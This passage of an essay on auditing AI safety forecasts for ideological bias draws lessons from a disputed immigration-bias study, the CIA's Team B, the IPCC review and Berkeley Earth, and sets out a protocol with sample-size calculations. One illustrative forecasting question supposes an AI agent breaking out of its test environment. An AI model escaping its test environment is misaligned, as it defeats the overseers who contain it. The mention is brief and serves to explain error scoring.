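Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the new figures but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection concerns the adjustment for discipline, which compares each team only with others in its disciplinary category. A team alone in its category has no comparison, so it drops out of the estimate. They say a coding error effectively removed four teams in this way, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

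Auspurg and Brüderl also object that the effect is close to zero unless the model adjusts for discipline. An effect that appears only after this adjustment can be genuine. If sociologists tended to favour immigration but also to use methods that produced low estimates, the two tendencies would cancel out until sociologists were compared with each other. But according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes the critique at length, Borjas and Breznau did not explain why discipline should hide the effect. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models and found a significant effect in three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

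In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), the original authors call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no need for a correction. They note that they had already acknowledged the small sample and the limits of their data.

Even if they are right about the coding, a result that depends on how one classifies four of 71 teams is fragile. But its fragility doesn't show that the teams were unbiased. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the headline "no evidence of ideological bias" is a weaker conclusion than it might seem.

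Both sides tested the result under many models and got opposite answers. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88 per cent of their 883 models, using a looser standard of significance, while Auspurg and Brüderl found one in under 4 per cent of theirs. Each pair chose which models to count. Running many robustness checks therefore gives little protection against bias if one side has chosen them all. Critics of an AI forecast should agree with the forecasters on a list of models before anyone runs them.

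It is also unclear which answer each team wanted. A commenter on the Stats and Society article mentioned libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare, while many left-wing academics would hope for the opposite. It was similarly unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred from METR.

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) found a similar pattern in published economics, after inferring economists' party leanings from the language they used. For instance, economists have estimated how much top earners' reported income changes when their taxes change. Replacing the most left-wing economists' estimate with the most right-wing economists' estimate would lower the optimal top tax rate from 84 to 58 per cent. This is consistent with politics affecting findings, but some economists may have adopted their politics because of what they found.

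For AI, the organisers could give several dozen teams METR's raw results and ask each to estimate when models will have an 80 per cent chance of completing a month-long software task. Beforehand, they would ask each researcher how likely they think catastrophe is and which answer they would prefer. They would also log every statistical model each team tried. They would then measure how closely the estimates followed the researchers' views and identify which modelling choices explained the connection.

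Several people, including Nguyen and Fithian, have already reanalysed METR's data, but they chose their own questions, so their results can't show how people with different views would answer the same question.

### Team B

An institution that suspects its experts of bias can also bring in people with the opposite view. In the mid-1970s, many American conservatives believed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was underestimating the Soviet Union. A board that advised the president on intelligence asked the agency to let outsiders write a competing assessment. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

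Sixteen outside experts, divided into three panels, received the classified data behind the official estimates. The panel on Soviet strategy and objectives, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, attracted the most attention, and "Team B" now usually refers to it alone. The government had in effect let critics of its Soviet policy control who joined. Paul Warnke, who became a senior arms-control official, complained that all the panel's members had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

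The panel concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war if deterrence failed. It argued that the official estimates were wrong to treat deterrence as an alternative to preparing for such a war, and called this "a grave and dangerous flaw" in its report, reproduced in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). It also argued that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet military spending and the threat from several weapons.

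Some of the panel's predictions were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, concluded from the declassified records that virtually all the panel's criticisms had been wrong. He wrote that whenever the panel had wrongly "corrected" the official estimates on specific points, it had made the threat seem greater. If he is right, these errors were all in the same direction, as we would expect from bias.

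Pipes maintained in 2003 that later evidence had proved Team B right about Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agreed that it was right on the main issues, but accepted that it had made mistakes. The political scientist Richard Betts argued that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Soviet plans for fighting a war were clearly offensive, as Team B said, but there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war at almost any cost. Team B could therefore have been right about the plans and still have exaggerated the danger.

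Most published verdicts on Team B come from people who had taken a side. A fairer assessment would score all of Team B's predictions alongside the CIA's estimates of the same quantities. The CIA's errors matter as much as Team B's, because replacing one set of analysts with another helps only if the new ones are more accurate.

Team B's treatment of missing evidence shows how an opposing team can raise a reasonable objection and still reach the wrong conclusion. The CIA had little evidence that the Soviet navy was close to an advance in detecting submarines. Team B answered that the US Navy had withheld relevant data from both teams, and that the chance of advanced Soviet research was above zero. This was a reasonable objection to treating the chance as zero, but it doesn't support a high estimate. Suppose that the CIA would have found signs of an advanced programme 30 per cent of the time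 if one existed, and never otherwise. Finding no signs should then have lowered the odds of a programme slightly, by 30 per cent.

The panel's conclusions reached the press soon after the 1976 presidential election and strongly influenced the next official estimate. Outside criticism might have exposed the CIA's unexamined assumptions, but the government chose critics who shared their own set of assumptions, and it didn't set up an equally independent team to challenge them. Even if the CIA's estimates had been biased towards complacency, this arrangement was likely to replace that bias with one towards alarm.

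An AI version would give two outside panels the same confidential company records, such as those METR saw at Anthropic. Worried forecasters would nominate one panel and sceptics the other. Both panels and the original investigators would make dated numerical forecasts, and the study would compare the groups' signed errors as the outcomes became known.

Existing AI studies have parts of this design. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical participants in an adversarial collaboration, but did not give them a company's private records. METR had such records for its study of Anthropic, but no opposing team examined them. A company might also be reluctant to admit panel members nominated by its harshest critics, and if it could veto them, the test would no longer be fair.

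## Designing an audit of AI safety forecasts

Critics have long accused climate scientists of being a close-knit field that picks its evidence to support alarming conclusions, and worried AI forecasters face the same charge. In 2010 a committee examined how the UN's climate panel wrote its reports, and in 2011 a critic of climate research published his own recalculation of the temperature record. Anyone designing an audit of AI forecasts can learn from both projects, particularly about why critics reject a result.

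### The review of the UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for 194 governments. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The mistake became a scandal in early 2010, shortly after someone leaked emails between prominent climate scientists. The UN and the IPCC responded by asking an association of national science academies to review the panel's procedures.

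The result was the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). A committee of twelve experts wrote it in four months, under a $950,000 contract with the UN's environment programme and with comments from more than 400 people. The committee examined the IPCC's process, but not whether its scientific conclusions were right. It found that the process had worked well overall, but that some authors had expressed high confidence in claims that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. Several people, including John Christy, a scientist who has often criticised the IPCC, told the committee that chapters didn't always cite views their lead authors disagreed with. The committee suggested that each chapter could list every paper its authors had considered.

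The IPCC had kept its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, so the committee could trace the glacier mistake. One reviewer had noticed that the draft contradicted itself, because it also said the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. Another had cited research suggesting that some of the glaciers were growing. The authors replied that they couldn't get this research and would consider it for the final version, but they left the claim in. An auditor can use records like these to check whether authors knew about contrary evidence, but can't tell from a single mistake which way the IPCC usually erred, especially when that mistake became famous because it was alarming.

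The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations and finished carrying them out in June 2012, according to its press release (IPCC 2012). It limited its leaders to one term, introduced a procedure for correcting errors and wrote new guidance on uncertainty. It declined to elect the head of its secretariat, according to its list of the changes.

In *IPCC report card*, a post on a climate scientists' blog, Gavin (2010) called the review "mostly sensible". Prominent critics were less impressed. Before the report came out, McIntyre (2010) complained in *IAC* that a spokesman had named him and the economist Ross McKitrick as examples of people the committee was interviewing, although nobody had asked either for an interview. In *McKitrick on the IPCC*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) thought the IPCC could largely ignore the recommendations.

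In 2014 a committee of British MPs found no systematic bias in the IPCC's work and gave the 2010 review most of the credit for recent improvements (Pidcock, 2014). Two sceptical members tried to rewrite the MPs' report. One of them, Peter Lilley, later quoted the 2010 review in a debate, saying that the IPCC had not followed the review's advice on probabilities and still practised "selective use of facts" (Parallel Parliament, *IPCC Fifth Assessment Report Debate*, 2014). Both sides could cite the review because it had examined the IPCC's procedures and left open whether the conclusions were exaggerated.

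### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had found problems in earlier climate studies that made him doubt whether the world was warming. His project, Berkeley Earth, combined 14.4 million temperature readings from 44,455 sites, according to a news report that famvin reposted. Earlier groups had used about a fifth as many station records. The project raised $623,087. The largest contribution, $150,000, came from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which had also supported opponents of mainstream climate science (Drumm, 2011). Bill Gates gave $100,000 (The Register, 2011).

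The team tested sceptics' main complaints about the temperature record: that cities warmed nearby thermometers, that many weather stations were badly placed, and that researchers had selected their data. In October 2011 it reported that land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the mid-1950s. This matched the existing American and British records, according to Scientific American's *Skeptical Research Effort Confirms Global Warming, Again*. The following year Muller called himself a "converted skeptic" and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause (quoted in Legal Planet's *Muller Serves Up a Koch Zero, No Ice*, 2012). The temperature result was more convincing because it surprised Muller and probably disappointed his largest donor. His team also published its data and programs so others could check them.

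The blogger Anthony Watts, who had criticised the placing of weather stations, praised the project's method in March 2011 and wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce". Planetsave (2011) later held this promise against him. When Muller told Congress that his preliminary results supported the existing records, Watts sent lawmakers a letter attacking the findings before the hearing had ended. In October he objected that the team had studied a different period from earlier work on station quality and had published before peer review. Both objections may have been reasonable, but he and Muller could have settled them before either saw a result.

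Other sceptics said they had never doubted the temperature record. Curry wrote that the real issue was whether human activity or natural variation dominated the climate, according to the National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*. She was right that a temperature record alone cannot settle that question. Similarly, if an audit confirmed a worried forecaster's track record on AI benchmarks, the argument could move to what happens after powerful AI arrives.

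### The protocol

Watts praised Muller's method early on but later objected to details of it. Worried and sceptical AI forecasters should therefore sign a detailed protocol before the auditors see any results. The protocol would state which findings count as evidence of bias in either direction, and each side would write down which findings would make it withdraw its accusation. Anyone who later rejected the audit would have to explain in public why they had changed their mind.

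The auditors would first list every forecast and study an organisation had started, including those it had abandoned, and check the list against grant applications, code repositories and bills for computing power. Suppose an organisation had started twenty studies, ten with worrying results and ten with reassuring ones, and had published nine of the worrying studies but only three of the reassuring ones. If the results had no effect on publication, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The reassuring studies might have been worse, however, so independent readers would have to grade each study's design before seeing its results.

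To test accuracy, each side would propose forecasting questions, and the auditors would draw equal numbers at random from the two lists. Every question would have a fixed date, a numerical threshold, a named source for the answer and a rule for what to do if that source disappeared. Forecasters would give probabilities, which the graders would not know. The graders would decide whether to cancel an ambiguous question before anyone worked out who would benefit. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, graded its own scenario and dropped some of the predictions between gradings.

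The two sides would also have to agree which answer to each question is more alarming. Suppose a forecaster's probability is ten percentage points too high for "an AI agent will break out of its test environment" and ten points too low for "the company will stop it within an hour". Her signed errors average zero, although she leaned towards alarm both times. The auditors would correct this by reversing the sign of the second error before averaging.

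A worried team and a sceptical team of reviewers would then read each of the organisation's reports and separately name up to ten pieces of omitted evidence that they thought mattered. The limit would help the organisation answer each item carefully. Drafts of the IPCC's 2007 report attracted 90,000 comments, more than its authors could answer carefully. The organisation would reply to each item in writing, saying whether its authors had known about the evidence and, if so, why they had left it out. Readers who didn't know which team had named an item would rate its importance. A long list from one team would prove little, because determined opponents can always find something missing. It would be stronger evidence of bias if most of the omissions that readers rated as important contradicted the report's conclusion.

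To check citations, auditors would need to trace them to their sources, as 1a3orn did for biological weapons, but with the authors' names hidden. Two people would separately code each citation, recording what the source measured and whether the citing author reported its main result and uncertainty. Writing style might still reveal which side an author was on, so the coders would also guess each author's side. If they were right much more than half the time, hiding the names hadn't worked.

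For forecasts that come from a model, opponents would choose alternative assumptions and defend them in writing before anyone ran the model. Five assumptions with two options each give 32 versions, and the auditors would publish all the results. The organisation would have to justify its choices if its published date was earlier than 30 of the 32 results, and so would a sceptic whose date was later than 30 of them. An extreme date would not prove bias, because an unusual assumption can be correct and the 32 versions need not be equally plausible.

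The auditors would apply every step to sceptical authors too. They could choose the authors whom legislators cite most often, in equal numbers from each side, and publish all the results on the same day. Many sceptics write essays that can't be scored because they give no probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, object to numerical estimates of extinction risk, but they could still say how likely AI is to reach a given benchmark score or level of sales. If an author declined to give probabilities, the auditors would report this and could still check the author's citations and omissions.

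### How many questions the audit needs

A forecaster's signed error varies a lot between questions even if she is unbiased. If she correctly gives events a 28 per cent chance, her error is −0.72 when one happens and +0.28 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of her error is about 0.45. Averaging over n independent questions divides that standard deviation by the square root of n.

Suppose the auditors want to detect an average signed error of ten percentage points. They accept a 5 per cent chance of finding bias in an unbiased forecaster, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a bias of this size if it exists. The number of independent questions they need is

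n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.45 / 0.10)² ≈ 159

An average error counts as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true bias must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for the auditors to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

Questions about AI are rarely independent. If they come in groups of ten and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the auditors need 1.9 times as many questions (1 + 9 × 0.1) as they would if errors were independent.

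| Average error to detect | Independent questions | Questions in groups of ten, correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 636 | 1,208 |
| 10 points | 159 | 302 |
| 20 points | 40 | 76 |

The figures in the last column are correct only if the groups are independent. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would stay above about 0.14 however many questions were added, and the audit could not reliably detect a bias smaller than about 40 points. The auditors therefore need questions on different subjects, spread over several years.

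Few individuals have answered enough questions for an audit to show whether they are biased. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were known, enough to detect an average error of about 20 points if the questions were independent. With only the four questions about AI, the error would have to be over 60 points. A test at the 5 per cent level would also wrongly flag about two in every forty unbiased forecasters. Auditors should therefore usually publish an estimate with its range instead of declaring someone biased. For instance, an average error of +12 points on 40 independent questions has a 95 per cent interval from −2 to +26.

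Auditors can more realistically judge worried or sceptical forecasters as a group than individually, but only if the forecasters answer different questions. If twenty people answer the same 40 questions, their scores all depend on the same 40 outcomes, so adding people does little to reduce the effect of luck. If each person instead answered 16 questions that no one else answered, the auditors would have 320 outcomes and could tell whether the group leaned one way, though not which members did.

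This method can't score forecasts of extinction, because only survivors could do the scoring and every probability above zero would look too high to them. The auditors could still check the evidence behind an extinction forecast, and whether the forecaster changed it as promised when a crux was resolved. Those checks would help show whether the forecaster had reasoned fairly, but not whether the probability was right.

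### Cost and confidentiality

The audit would probably cost more than either of the climate projects, because it would combine their tasks and last for several years. A well-funded organisation such as METR could afford to take part fully, but a blogger could not, so individual authors could answer the forecasting questions and let the auditors examine only what they had published. Ordinary peer review is cheaper, but *Peer Review* points out that reviewers, unlike financial auditors, rarely try to replicate or test any part of a study.

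AI companies would also object that a full register would reveal commercial secrets or dangerous findings. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem. They propose measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, such as staff numbers and the use of computing power. Companies could report some of these confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals, and could show the most sensitive ones only to outside auditors. An audit of forecasts could treat abandoned studies in the same way. It could also include a public table of what the auditors had seen but could not describe, like the one in METR's report on Anthropic.

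California already requires some of this disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act doesn't require them to list abandoned studies, and it doesn't cover independent forecasters. Forcing bloggers and small charities to disclose every unfinished forecast would be intrusive, so funders could instead make registration a condition of their grants. Leading medical journals applied similar pressure in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

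### Gaming and the choice of auditors

An organisation could cheat by exploring a question informally and registering the study only once it liked the answer. Interviews with former staff might expose this, but the auditors would probably miss some cases. A forecaster could also offset exaggeration on important questions with understatement on trivial ones. To make this harder, the auditors should report signed errors separately for each subject, along with Brier scores, in which opposite errors don't cancel out.

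Forecasters who know they will be scored might copy the consensus. This might improve their forecasts, but the audit would no longer measure their normal habits. The auditors should therefore also score forecasts that participants published before agreeing to take part, and include every forecast that meets a fixed rule so that nobody can pick only the best ones.

Finding impartial auditors may be the hardest problem. The field is small, and Coefficient Giving has funded much of it. McKitrick made a similar complaint about the IPCC, quoting an email in which one of its authors wrote that "getting people we know and trust is vital". The 2010 review recommended rules for everyone directly involved in preparing IPCC reports, and the IPCC responded with its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011). Such rules can exclude people with obvious financial interests, but they don't remove friendships or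 shared assumptions.

The British MPs suggested that a small team of scientists from outside climate research should observe the IPCC's review process from start to finish. Similarly, most of the auditors of AI safety forecasts could be medical statisticians, accountants or weather forecasters. They might miss technical mistakes, so specialists from both sides would advise them but have no vote. Each side could strike three names from a list of twelve candidates, which would leave at least six and prevent either side from choosing the whole panel.

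The auditors should also receive a fixed fee from funders on both sides, with no promise of further work if they find bias, so that their pay doesn't depend on their findings. In the 2014 debate, Lilley compared the IPCC to a building surveyor who finds damp because finding problems is his job, and said he paid his own surveyor only for the survey.
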